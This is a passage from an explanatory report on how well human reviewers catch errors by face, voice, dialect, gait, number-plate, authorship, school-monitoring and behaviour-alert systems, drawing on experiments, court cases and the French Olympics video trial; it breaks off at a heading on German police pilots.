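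Participants' accuracy rose from 65 per cent before the system's verdict to 79 per cent after it, still far below the system's own 92 per cent. People changed their answers more often after two seconds' viewing than after ten, and their accuracy improved more. The decisions in the paper add up to 1,513 switches to the system's answer when it was right and 138 when it was wrong. Deferring to a more accurate system is mostly a good policy, but a human check is meant to prevent errors like those 138, in all of which the person had first answered correctly.

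People were much more likely to switch to the system's wrong answer when they were unsure of their own. They did so on 33 per cent of the pairs where they had first been guessing, and on 7 per cent of those where they had been definite. The researchers had expected people to accept more of the system's errors under time pressure. People did, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the experiment included only two system errors at each viewing time, too few to settle the question.

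In live use, errors are also rare. Papesh and Goldinger found that people missed about a quarter of mismatched pairs of faces when half of all pairs were mismatched, and nearly half when only a tenth were. Recent evidence is less clear. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, gave 78 people AI advice on a face-matching task in which 50, 10 or 5 per cent of pairs were mismatched. Accuracy on mismatches did not differ significantly between these rates, though people leaned towards answering "match" when mismatches were rare.

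The results may disagree because Papesh and Goldinger told people after each answer whether it was right, and Kokje and colleagues did not. Live operators do get such feedback, because the officer who stops someone reports back, so the older and more worrying result may be the better guide to a control room. The newer test was also weak, because a 5 per cent mismatch rate in a block of 40 pairs means only two mismatches.

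### A second reviewer

A common remedy is to require two people to agree before anyone acts, as the EU's AI Act does for some identification systems. This helps less if both people make the same mistakes.

Suppose that each reviewer accepts a share *p* of false matches, and that the correlation between their decisions is *r*, where zero means independent and one means identical. The chance that both accept a given false match is

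*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

With *p* at 21 per cent, the formula gives 0.21², or about 4 per cent, if the decisions are independent, and 0.044 + 0.083, or about 13 per cent, if their correlation is 0.5. The same formula applies to true matches, where *p* is 67 per cent, but there the second reviewer makes the result worse.

| Rule | False matches accepted | True matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
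| One reviewer | 21% | 67% |
| Two must agree, independent decisions | 4% | 45% |
| Two must agree, correlation of 0.5 | 13% | 56% |
| Two out of three, independent decisions | 11% | 75% |

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, but zero would be much less plausible, because both reviewers look at the same pair of faces and people agree closely about which strangers look alike. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024), separate groups rated the same mismatched pairs, and the groups' average ratings correlated at about 0.9. Two individuals would agree less closely than two group averages. But if both can see the software's verdict, or the second can see the first one's answer, the experiment with the labels suggests that their answers will become more alike.

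Whether a second reviewer is worth having also depends on how many of the matches are correct. Adding one prevents the wrong acceptance of a share of false matches equal to 0.21 × 0.79 × (1 − *r*), but loses a share of correct matches equal to 0.67 × 0.33 × (1 − *r*), where *r* is the correlation between the two reviewers' decisions. The ratio between these shares doesn't depend on *r*. London had about 207 correct alerts for every false one, so a second reviewer with these error rates would lose about 275 correct alerts for each wrong acceptance prevented. This overstates the loss because the true matches in the experiment were unusually hard, but even a tenth of it would be large.

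In a database search, by contrast, if 98 of every 100 top candidates are wrong, as the Scottish results roughly suggest, the same second reviewer would prevent about 37 wrong acceptances for each correct one lost. The rule seems well worth applying there, particularly since the second reviewer doesn't have to decide before someone walks away.

Majority decisions by three reviewers, shown in the last row of the table, deserve more attention than they get. They improve the results in both columns compared with a single reviewer, at least when the three decide independently. They need more staff and time, which rules them out in the street but not in an office where a case can wait a few hours.

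### Better reviewers

Practice alone does not seem to make people good at catching face recognition errors. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces and more than 60 per cent of those for children. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Other researchers have found the same of notaries and supermarket cashiers. In one study, German passport officers did better than novices, but those who had been longest in the job tended to do worse. Mueller and colleagues think this may mean that the officers' advantage came from their initial training.

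Forensic face examiners and super-recognisers do reliably better. Examiners are trained to compare faces feature by feature instead of relying on an overall impression, and they often have days or weeks for a case. Super-recognisers have an exceptional natural ability to remember or match faces. They are better than most people at telling matching faces from non-matching ones, and on hard pairs they also require more likeness before answering "same". Ability varies a good deal within both groups, and an untrained student occasionally beats an expert.

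That variation is a reason to test people before giving them the job, since their own estimates of their accuracy are a poor guide. Among the Londoners whom Mueller and colleagues tested, the correlation between those estimates and actual accuracy was only 0.34. Participants who did better without help also made better use of the software's advice. Training may help the rest. Teaching novices which features to look at, such as the ears, can improve their accuracy, though results vary with the training method.

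### Combining judgements instead of checking them

In all the arrangements so far, the person reviews the machine's decision. Alternatively, the person and the machine can judge a pair of faces separately, and someone can combine their answers. Phillips and colleagues tested this in 2018 and found that combining one forensic examiner's ratings with those of the best algorithm gave perfect accuracy on a hard test of 20 pairs. Work by Towler and colleagues in 2023 suggests that this can succeed because experts and algorithms can use different features to tell faces apart, so each may be right where the other is wrong.

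The researchers rescale the software's similarity scores to match the range of the human rating scale, then average the two numbers for each pair. They measure accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen true match gets a higher combined rating than a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, reanalysed data from the 2018 test and an earlier one and found that combining a person's judgement with the software's helps when the two are about equally good. In the earlier test, a person could score up to 0.092 below the software and still improve the combined result. People who scored lower than that usually made it worse.

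| | Earlier test: 73 people, 84 pairs | 2018 test: 184 people, 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Everyone combined with the software | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Only those close enough to the software combined, software alone for the rest | 0.969 | 0.975 |

In the earlier test, 18 of the 73 combinations did worse than the software alone. In the 2018 test, which included experts as well as students, combining everyone with the software gave a lower average accuracy than using the software alone. Adding a human therefore does not guarantee greater accuracy, even with the best method found so far. The bottom row somewhat overstates the benefit of the selective approach, because Phillips and colleagues chose the cut-off that worked best on the same data. Software has also improved a great deal since these algorithms, the older of which dates from 2015, and fewer people will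 be close enough in accuracy to a better algorithm to improve its results.

The method is also hard to apply in live use, because it needs a human rating made independently of the machine, and an operator who receives an alert already knows the machine's result.

### Hiding the verdict or the score

A system could withhold its verdict until the person has decided. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested this with 86 people and an AI system that was 92.5 per cent accurate. In one condition, people saw the verdict together with the faces. In another, they answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted their answer, which they could then change.

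Overall accuracy was about the same whether people saw the AI's verdict at once or only after committing to their own answer. When they saw it afterwards, they adopted fewer of the AI's errors (0.9 per cent of all pairs, against 2.1 per cent). But in a further 1.9 per cent of pairs they had already made the same mistake on their own, and because the verdict matched their answer, nothing prompted a second look. In total, people shared the AI's mistake in 2.8 per cent of pairs when the verdict came afterwards and 2.1 per cent when it came at once. The AI was wrong about 7.5 per cent of pairs, so people missed roughly 38 per cent of its errors when they answered first and 28 per cent when they saw the verdict at once.

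The evidence on similarity scores is just as mixed. Mueller and colleagues gave one group of Londoners the score and another only the verdict, with mismatches making up a tenth of the pairs. Both groups improved by about the same amount, but the verdict-only group leaned more towards answering "match" and became as confident about borderline pairs as about clear ones. The researchers recommend showing the score, but their software made no mistakes on these faces, so the experiment could not show whether a score helps people catch errors. When Kokje and colleagues added scores to verdicts that were sometimes wrong, people did slightly better on the pairs the AI had judged correctly but no better on those it had got wrong.

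Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) came closest to a realistic test of candidate lists in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*. They copied the search screen that Italian police use, which returns 50 ranked faces, and gave it to 180 people without police experience. Half the lists did not contain the right person. Some participants saw no similarity percentages, some saw them, and some saw them but were told to ignore them. The percentages had no significant overall effect on accuracy.

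The layout of the faces affected how often participants made mistakes. When the right person was missing, those who saw many faces on a screen wrongly picked somebody 28 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for those who saw four at a time. Among those who saw one face at a time, the rate was 24 per cent without percentages, 44 per cent with them, and 52 per cent when participants were told to ignore them. Each of those groups had only 20 people, and the pattern fell just short of statistical significance. The result is still discouraging for any force that shows its officers a score and tells them to disregard it.

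### From the laboratory to the control room

All of these results come from tests in which nobody could be arrested. White and colleagues came closest to live conditions by testing working passport officers on a system they knew. Some of the remedies are in live use, but their effects have not been measured well. The Met has used officers with exceptional memories for faces, but the available figures count identifications, not mistakes. No one knows how many of the alerts that staff declined to confirm in the New Zealand supermarket trial were correct. The experiments described here include no live tests of combining independent ratings or of withholding the system's verdict or score.

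A police force would also have too few false alerts to measure precisely how well its own operators catch them. In London, operators caught four of ten false alerts in a year, which is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. To get a more precise estimate within a reasonable time, the force would have to insert known false matches among the real alerts and count how many its operators let through.

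## Checking matches from voice, gait and text

Reviewers usually have less to help them when they check a voice, a walk or a threatening message than when they check a face match. With a face, they have two pictures to compare, and most people recognise faces every day. Even with number plates, where anyone can compare two short strings of letters and digits, police still stop the wrong drivers.

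### What a voice comparison can claim

Police compare voices when they have a recording of an unknown speaker, such as a threatening phone call, and one of a known speaker, such as a suspect's interview. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and rejects the idea, implied by the popular word "voiceprint", that a voice is a fixed mark like a fingerprint. People sound different when they are tired, ill, under stress or on a bad line, and their speech changes over the years. Queen Elizabeth II's vowels, for example, shifted between her Christmas broadcasts of the 1950s and those of the early 1970s. Different people's voices also overlap, so a close resemblance can't establish identity by itself.

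Many forensic scientists therefore report a likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the evidence would be if one person had made both recordings with how probable it would be if two people had:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | same speaker) / P(evidence | different speakers)

Suppose software compares the threatening call with the suspect's interview and produces a score. In tests on recordings of similar quality, 60 per cent of pairs from the same speaker score in a similar range, compared with 3 per cent of pairs from different speakers. The likelihood ratio is 60/3 = 20.

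The probability that the suspect made the call also depends on the other evidence, so a ratio of 20 does not mean that he is 20 times as likely as not to be the caller. If 200 other men could equally well have made the call, the odds against him start at 200 to 1. The voice evidence reduces them to 10 to 1, which makes the probability that he is the caller about 9 per cent. If phone records leave only the suspect and his flatmate, the same ratio raises the probability from 50 to 95 per cent.

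Investigators most easily forget the 3 per cent in the example, which measures how common such a resemblance is among other speakers. The figure changes with the comparison population. A resemblance that is rare among all English speakers may be common among young men from one town.

### Listening as a check

The obvious way to check a voice match is to listen. *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts* (Basu, Bali and colleagues, 2022) tested how well this works, using pairs of recordings, each about 15 seconds long, that imitated the conditions of a real case. One recording in each pair resembled a landline call with people talking in the background, and the other resembled an interview in an echoing room with a noisy ventilation system. The 169 listeners, who were not required to have any expertise, heard 61 pairs and gave a likelihood ratio for each.

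Automatic speaker-recognition software classified 87 per cent of the pairs correctly, and every listener did worse. Spanish speakers, who were less familiar with the language of the recordings, did worse than English speakers. Americans did somewhat worse than Australians, whose accent the recordings featured.

The main measure in the study also took account of how strongly people committed themselves. It is called the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

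*C* = ½ [average of log₂(1 + 1/*LR*) over same-speaker pairs + average of log₂(1 + *LR*) over different-speaker pairs]

A lower log-likelihood-ratio cost is better. Someone who always answers 1, meaning that the evidence favours neither side, has a cost of 1. A ratio of 100 counts as 0.01 in the average when the speakers are the same person but as 6.7 when they are not, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh many correct answers. The software had a cost of 0.42 and the best listener 0.51. For 104 of the 169 listeners the cost was 1 or more, so a court would have done at least as well by ignoring them.

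Basu and colleagues then showed the software's likelihood ratios to 57 new listeners, who could also play the recordings. These listeners did much better than people who had only listened, but none outperformed the software alone. Those who did best stayed close to its ratios. In the face experiments, people also improved with the software's help but still did worse than the software alone.

Discussion seems to help people compare voices. *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts* (Bali, Basu and colleagues, 2024), a later part of the same project, asked 23 groups of five to twelve people to agree on answers, as a jury would. The software did better than 18 of the groups on the study's cost measure, but better than only about half of them on a plain count of errors. The twelve pairs put the software at a disadvantage, because they over-represented cases it had already found difficult.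 The groups did better than their members had alone, and better than an average of the members' separate answers. An organisation that wants a second opinion on a voice might therefore do well to have reviewers each write down an answer and then discuss it.

Voice comparison isn't easy, even with cleaner recordings. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) collected nearly 125,000 judgements from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 American public figures, mostly taken from interviews and podcasts or cloned by software.

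| What listeners compared with a real recording | Share who answered "same person" |
|---|---|
| Another real recording of the same speaker | 69% |
| A software clone of the same speaker | 59% |
| A real recording of someone of the same sex and similar age and accent | 26% |

The first and last rows correspond to a sensitivity, *d′*, of about 1.1. Untrained reviewers scored 1.24 on the hardest face pairs, which researchers had chosen because the faces looked alike. The voices here were matched on sex, age and accent at most. The four best of the eleven computer models that Tang and Groh tested had error rates below 2 per cent when judged against the speakers' true identities.

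Recognising a suspect's voice does little to rule out an AI-generated clone. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners accepted a clone as the same person about 80 per cent of the time, almost as often as they accepted a genuine second recording. When asked directly whether a voice was artificial, they were right only about 60 per cent of the time. A reviewer would do better to ask where the file came from and who has handled it.

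### When nobody can check the answer by ear

Basu and colleagues conclude that judges should rely only on expert evidence from a validated system and should not compare voices themselves. (One of them, Geoffrey Morrison, directs a forensic consultancy.) The evidence supports this advice for untrained listeners but is weaker for specialists. Basu and colleagues cite two earlier tests in which trained practitioners did as well as or better than an automatic system, though the software has since improved.

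Specialists rarely rely on software alone. Yang and colleagues report a survey of 39 practitioners in 23 countries, in which 41 per cent used automatic speaker recognition and all of those combined it with human analysis. Methods vary widely, and some laboratories still compare spectrograms, which are pictures of the energy in speech, although a committee of America's National Research Council urged great caution about the method in 1979.

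An investigator who can't judge the voices can still check the conditions under which the software produced its result. The software in the courtroom experiments scored 0.21 on full-length recordings and 0.42 on the 15-second extracts, using a cost measure where lower is better, so the length of the call alone can change how much weight a result deserves. Laboratory results are of little help in judging this. Yang and colleagues quote error rates of 0.87 and 0.39 per cent for two leading designs on a standard set of recordings, but warn against applying such figures to a case with a different microphone, language or style of speech.

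A good average can also hide poor performance for some speakers. *CoLMbo-SV* (2026) cites a 2024 study of a forensic system that performed well overall but much worse for a minority of speakers. The paper proposes a language model that explains each comparison and ties every figure to a measured property of the sound. This would give a reviewer more to inspect, but a fluent explanation might also persuade someone who cannot tell whether it is right.

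Examiners can also decline to answer, which is much better for the person under suspicion than a forced guess. In a large American study of spectrogram comparison, published in 1972, examiners who had to decide every case wrongly identified about 6 per cent of different speakers as the same person. The researchers estimated that this would fall to 2 per cent if examiners could withhold an opinion when unsure, but about a quarter of comparisons would then be left undecided. A later survey of FBI examiners reported only 0.31 per cent false identifications, but the examiners had reached a decision in just 35 per cent of comparisons. A laboratory that advertises a low error rate should therefore say how often it gives no answer.

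### Germany's dialect tool

Germany's asylum office, BAMF, uses speech software called DIAS to help check where applicants come from. DIAS classifies a speaker's dialect but does not identify the speaker. Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026) describes the procedure, which the office can use for applicants over 14 who lack identity papers or whose papers look doubtful. The applicant describes a picture over the telephone for two or three minutes. The software then reports a percentage for each likely dialect, for example 85 per cent Gulf Arabic and 10 per cent Levantine. It covers five groups of Arabic dialects, as well as Dari and Farsi.

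The result is advisory. The internal instruction *Dienstanweisung für das AVS* describes the tool as supportive and not obligatory, and a caseworker can raise a contradiction at the applicant's hearing. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 19/1663*, a parliamentary paper from 2018, the office had produced 1,200 usable analyses by October 2017 and planned to extend the tool nationwide the following April.

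BAMF puts the recognition rate at up to 85 per cent, so at least 15 per cent of results are wrong. Suppose 1,000 applicants take the test and 900 have told the truth about their origin. If every wrong result contradicts the applicant's account, 135 truthful people will get a contradictory result. Even if all 100 who lied get one too, more than half of the contradictions will be false. The real shares are unknown, and some wrong results will do no harm because dialect areas cross borders. But a caseworker who treats a contradiction as an 85 per cent chance of a lie makes the same mistake as a detective who reads a similarity score as a probability of guilt.

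A caseworker who doesn't speak Arabic can't hear whether the software has confused two dialects, and the main alternative evidence is the applicant's own account, which is already in doubt. People from border regions, speakers of minority dialects and those who have spent years in several countries are especially likely to get a misleading result. Mark Liberman, who directs the American consortium that supplies most of the training data, told AlgorithmWatch that he was sceptical about training a machine to classify spoken Farsi, Dari and Pashto (*The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software*). BAMF stopped using the tool for Pashto in April 2023.

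According to Verfassungsblog, staff aren't properly trained in the tool's limits, and the office can't say precisely how much weight the tool's results carry in decisions. A technical university in Nuremberg evaluated the software in 2024, but as of June 2026 the office had not published the results. Without them, outsiders can't tell how often caseworkers disregard the software's result. A human expert in the dialect could listen to the same recording, and the office would have good reason to request this whenever the software contradicts an applicant.

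### Recognising people by their walk

Gait software tracks either the body's outline or its joints through a stride, and clothing and camera angle affect both methods. A long coat changes the outline and hides the knees. A camera in front of a person shows shoulder sway but little of the stride length, while one at the side shows the reverse. Shoes, a heavy bag and the ground change the walk itself. In 2005 Sarkar and colleagues published a test on 122 people in which a basic program identified 78 per cent in the easiest condition and 3 per cent in the hardest. The surface and the time between recordings had the largest effects.

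Newer software is more accurate, but clothing still affects it. Chao and colleagues' *GaitSet* (2019), an influential design, ranked the right person first 95 per cent of the time when people walked normally in a laboratory, 87 per cent when they carried a bag and 70 per cent when they wore a coat. Fan and colleagues' *OpenGait* (2023) reports that the same design ranked the right person first only about 37 per cent of the time on footage from a supermarket with 39 cameras, while the paper's own design reached 65 per cent.

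The most ambitious recent work, *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), combines gait with face and body shape. It used footage from a US intelligence research programme, including video taken from long distances and raised cameras. The system missed about a third fewer of the people on a watchlist than an earlier version did, when set so that 1 per cent of people not on the list trigger an alert. In a crowd of 100,000, that setting would produce about 1,000 false alerts, ten times the maximum that British police guidance suggests for face recognition. The system also took part in an official US evaluation in 2025, but this tested face recognition in video, so it isn't independent evidence about gait.

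There are few documented cases of police using gait recognition. The Associated Press reported in 2018 that police in Beijing and Shanghai were using gait software from a Chinese company, Watrix. The company's chief executive said it worked at up to 50 metres and was 94 per cent accurate. The report is evidence that police had the software, but the accuracy figure is a vendor's claim and means little without knowing the size of the database and how many strangers the software wrongly picked out.

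British courts have more experience with human gait experts, often podiatrists, who compare CCTV of an offender with video of a suspect. They look for features such as a foot that turns outwards or an unusual swing of one arm. A juror can see these too if someone points them out, but neither the juror nor the expert can tell from the footage how many other people walk that way. In a 2017 primer for courts, the Royal Society and the Royal Society of Edinburgh said there was no evidence that a person's gait is unique, and no adequate database showing how common such features are. Without such a database, an expert has no sound way to calculate a likelihood ratio.

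The experts' accuracy is also modest. Birch and colleagues reported in 2013 that seven experienced analysts picked the right walker 71 per cent of the time. An expert can reasonably say that two walks share certain features, or that a marked difference counts against the suspect being the offender, but the evidence falls well short of identifying someone. A reviewer of gait software has even less basis for an identification, since the program may have relied on the person's coat rather than their walk.

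### A misread number plate

Police number-plate readers check each passing vehicle against a list of stolen or wanted ones. A misread character produces a false alert only if the wrong plate is on the list, which is rare for any one car, but the cameras read a great many cars. Suppose they misread 1 per cent of a million plates, and one in 1,000 of the misread versions is listed. That gives ten false alerts. If one in 20,000 of the passing vehicles really is listed, there will also be about 50 correct alerts, so one alert in six is false. An officer who looks at the plate should catch nearly all of these errors.

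On the night of 30 March 2009, a camera on a San Francisco police car misread a 3 on the plate of Denise Green's Lexus as a 7, according to a federal appeals court's 2014 judgment in *Green v. City and County of San Francisco*. The misread number belonged to a stolen GMC truck. The photograph was too dark and blurred to read, and the officers in the camera car had not managed to check the plate by eye. They radioed the misread number to a dispatcher, who confirmed that it belonged to a stolen vehicle. The dispatcher had checked only the number the officers gave, so the check repeated the camera's mistake.

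Another officer, Sergeant Ja Han Kim, heard the radio traffic and saw the Lexus. He followed it and waited behind it at a red light, but did not read the whole plate or ask the dispatcher what kind of vehicle was missing. He treated the stop as high-risk and called for help. Several officers pointed guns at Green, who was 47 and had done nothing wrong, and made her kneel in handcuffs. They found the error when someone ran the correct plate.

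San Francisco already trained its officers to check both the plate and the list before a stop. But the police had no clear rule on whether the officers with the camera or the officer making the stop should do this, so each could assume the other had done it. The city conceded that an unconfirmed alert did not justify a stop. The appeals court sent the case back for a jury to decide whether Kim had acted reasonably, and the city later settled with Green for $495,000.

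Police can make a wrongful stop even when they read the plate correctly. In 2018, officers in California held Brian Hofer, a privacy campaigner, and his brother at gunpoint in a rental car that was still listed as stolen, although police had recovered it after an earlier theft. To avoid the mistake, the officers would have had to check whether the entry was current. In Aurora, Colorado, in 2020, officers handcuffed children from a family whose car had the same plate number as a stolen motorcycle from Montana. Those officers would have had to check the state and type of vehicle.

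Virginia has written part of this into law. Since July 2025, an alert there does not by itself give police reasonable suspicion for a stop. An officer must either develop separate grounds or confirm that the plate or the vehicle's identifying features match the information in the database. This would have protected Green, but it might not have protected the family in Aurora, since a matching plate could satisfy the law's wording. It would not have helped Hofer, because his rental car matched an entry that should have been removed. A better rule would hold the officer who makes the stop responsible and require a match of plate, state and vehicle, as well as a fresh check of the list. These checks take perhaps a minute, which police usually have when they are already following the car.

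### Who wrote this?

Authorship analysis compares the writing habits in an anonymous message with those of known people. Researchers increasingly report the result as a likelihood ratio, as they do with voices. Ishihara (2017), in *Strength of linguistic text evidence*, tested a combined method on chat messages from 115 authors. With samples of 1,500 words, its log-likelihood-ratio cost, an error measure on which lower is better, was 0.15. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) extends the approach to Japanese.

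A reviewer can read both texts and spot a shared misspelling or odd use of commas but, as with gait, it is hard to know how many other people do the same. Anyone can also copy a spelling mistake. Threats are usually much shorter than 1,500 words, so the good results from long samples may not apply to the messages that worry police most. When there is too little text, the reviewer should report no conclusion and look for evidence of who controlled the account or device.

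### Messages that pupils write

Thousands of American school districts use software to look for signs of violence or self-harm in what pupils write on school accounts and devices. At Gaggle, one of the main suppliers, the company's own staff review flagged items before alerting a school. In urgent cases they call a school official, and if nobody answers they may ask the police to check on the child.

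The best public figures on false alarms come from Lawrence, Kansas. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reports that Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework. One student said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Gaggle's procedure is for its staff to review flagged items before alerting a district. If they did so here, they passed on about 800 non-issues.

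Some of those were not errors in the ordinary sense, because a reviewer at a company who sees a violent passage and doesn't know the child may be right to pass it on. School officials in Lawrence say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, though nobody has a reliable count of the threats it missed. Still, each unnecessary alert means an adult has read something a child wrote, and there are many such alerts. In Vancouver, Washington, nearly 2,200 students, about 10 per cent of the district, were flagged in one year, according to Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. At the district's arts school the figure was about one in four, perhaps because pupils there write more fiction. One was called in over a short story with mildly violent imagery.

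A reviewer can inspect a message more easily than a voice or a walk, but the conversation around it is usually missing. In August 2023 a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee, whose friends had been teasing her by calling her Mexican, replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday. Gaggle's software flagged it, and police arrested her that same morning. According to her mother, they strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. Anyone who had read the whole chat and talked to the girls would have had good reason to doubt that the joke was a threat.

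The school may have felt it had little choice. Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Staff could still decide that a message was not a threat, but the law gave them a strong reason not to take the risk. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said that the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the incident as "a teachable moment". His criticism is fair but incomplete, because a company that sends alerts to schools under such a law can foresee that some of them will report the alerts to the police.

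Police also become involved when a child seems to be in danger. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations for psychiatric assessment, or about one for every seven alerts. Some may have saved a life, but others may have done harm, since a lawyer quoted by Lurye says that many children remember the experience as traumatic. A school can't tell which hospitalisations helped without following up each case.

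Sometimes the software removes the evidence that a reviewer needs. In Lawrence, the principal's office called in students from a photography class because Gaggle had flagged their pictures as possible nudity. Gaggle had already deleted the pictures from their school accounts, but students who had kept copies on their own devices could show that the alarm was false.

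## Alerts about behaviour and movement

An operator who gets an alert about a fight outside a station may have less time to check it than a reviewer has to check a pupil's flagged message, because the fight may be over in a minute. The operator has a few seconds of video and the label "fight", with no watchlist photograph to compare, and has to decide whether the label fits the video and then whether anyone needs to respond.

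### Defining an event

People have to define an abandoned bag before software can report one. They choose which part of the picture to watch, how far away the owner must be and how many minutes must pass. A model then scores the video for a bag with nobody near it, and the software raises an alert if the score stays above a threshold for the chosen time. If staff cut that time from four minutes to two, the software will raise more alerts even if passengers behave as before.

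An alert about behaviour can be correct under the system's rule and still be useless. If the rule counts a bag as abandoned after three minutes, a traveller who leaves a suitcase by a bench to queue for coffee can trigger an alert, although nobody is in danger. An operator who dismisses that alert may be using a narrower definition of "abandoned" than the engineers did. A face match, by contrast, is either right or wrong about who the person is, even if nobody in the control room knows which.

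Definitions also vary between cities. Mannheim's police software looks for punches, kicks, shoves and defensive postures, while Hamburg's also reports people lying down, according to *„Eine reale Gefahr“* (2026), an interview on the German news site netzpolitik.org. Mannheim's police can't simply add this, because state law limits automatic analysis to behaviour that suggests a crime. The state's interior ministry explained the limit in its reply to Mayr, Sturm and colleagues' *Stand der Umsetzung des intelligenten Videoschutzes* (2025), a set of questions from members of the state parliament. Mannheim's software should therefore not send an alert when someone has a heart attack, although Hamburg's should. The state government wants to include medical emergencies and is examining whether it must change the law first.

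How much an operator can check depends on the kind of event:

| Alert | What the video can show | What would settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a railway tunnel | Somebody in a place closed to the public | A second look, and a list of who is working there |
| Abandoned bag | A bag with nobody near it | Finding the owner |
| Fight | Blows, or movements that resemble them | A longer clip, or asking the people involved |
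| Gun | An object in a hand | A clear view of the object |
| Aggression, or intent to steal | Gestures, posture, a path through a shop | Often nothing the operator can get |

Transport for London had trouble detecting aggression when it tested video analysis at Willesden Green Underground station from October 2022 to September 2023. The software looked for weapons, possible fare dodging and people standing too close to the platform edge, according to *TfL Plans Use of AI to Identify Risks on Platforms* (2025), a local news report. The magazine WIRED, which obtained internal documents on the trial, reported in 2024 that the developers had too few examples of aggressive behaviour to train a model, so they had the software report raised arms instead. An operator can easily confirm that a man has raised his arms, but he may be threatening someone or waving to a friend.

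Emotions are even harder to recognise. A 2019 review led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett found that people scowl only about 30 per cent of the time when angry, and also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. An operator who looks at a scowling face and agrees with the label "angry" has only added a second guess based on the same picture. EU law bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Where such software remains legal, alerts would be more accurate if they described only the scowl or the raised arms and left the interpretation to the operator.

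### The French trial

France has the best-documented trial of behaviour alerts. The national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras in its stations and trains but only a few dozen video operators, so nobody watches most of the footage. A law of 19 May 2023, passed for the Paris Olympics, allowed real-time software analysis of images from security cameras and drones until 31 March 2025. The police and transport operators could use the software only to protect sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people, including the transport serving those events.

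The law barred facial recognition and all other biometric identification. It also required the systems to remain under their users' control at all times, and no alert could by itself justify a prosecution or a decision about an individual. A decree then listed eight events that the software could report. For instance, it could flag an abandoned bag but not search for the owner.

The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, upheld these rules but tightened one of them. The text allowed a prefect, the state's local representative, to end an authorisation, and so stop the system, once the reasons for granting it no longer held. The Council ruled that the prefect must do so immediately.

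It was less clear how freely operators could reject an alert. The national human rights commission, the CNCDH, warned in June 2024 that automation bias would lead them to follow the system's suggestions more than control it. The official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), attached great importance to operators' autonomy but found that the software did not show them what had triggered an alert. An operator looking at an image of a crowded concourse may struggle to tell that an alert is wrong without knowing the reason for it.

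The evaluation's verdicts on detection differ sharply between the eight events:

| Permitted event | How well the software detected it |
|---|---|
| Person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive area | Satisfactory overall |
| Person or vehicle going against the normal direction of travel | Satisfactory overall |
| Too many people in one place | Satisfactory overall |
| Crowd surge | Uncertain |
| Abandoned object | Uneven |
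| Weapon | Uneven for firearms |
| Fire breaking out | Very unsatisfactory |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Very unsatisfactory |

The software worked best when staff could define the event by a spatial rule. For intrusion, they can draw a line round a closed area, and anyone inside it counts as an intruder. Intrusion and wrong-way movement alerts were also the most useful in practice. Detecting a person on the ground is harder because the decree's definition requires a fall. If the software detects only someone lying down, it must infer whether they fell, and a rough sleeper or a tired festival-goer may look much the same.

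These verdicts rest on limited evidence. Four organisations took part (the Paris police, SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes), and the evaluation dealt mainly with one company's product. Results depended heavily on how carefully staff had calibrated each camera. The Comité d'évaluation also found it difficult to measure how many events the software missed, since somebody would have to watch all the footage to find them.

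The alerts led to few police or security interventions. The software was of limited use where many officers were already present, as they were at almost every important location during the Games. Dumortier (2026), in *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO*, notes that both the evaluators and members of parliament found that the software had not contributed significantly to security at the Games.

Parliament nevertheless leaned towards continuing. A 2025 report from the upper house, the Sénat, found the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. It gave several reasons to extend the trial, including that all four users had praised the technology. A report from the lower house, the Assemblée nationale, also favoured an extension, describing the tool as interesting but concluding that it was too early to judge it. In April 2025 the Constitutional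 Council struck down a first attempt to extend the trial to March 2027, because Parliament had attached it to a transport security law to which it was too loosely related. The government then put the trial into its bill for the 2030 Winter Games, with an end date of 31 December 2027.

There is a reasonable case for the extension, because the software is meant to help where police are scarce. The Olympics were an odd place to test that, and a longer trial in ordinary conditions could produce better evidence. But if Parliament treats weak results as a reason to continue, no result would count as failure. It could avoid this by deciding in advance which results would end detection of each type of event. On the evidence so far, fire and fall detection would be dropped first.

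### Police pilots in Germany

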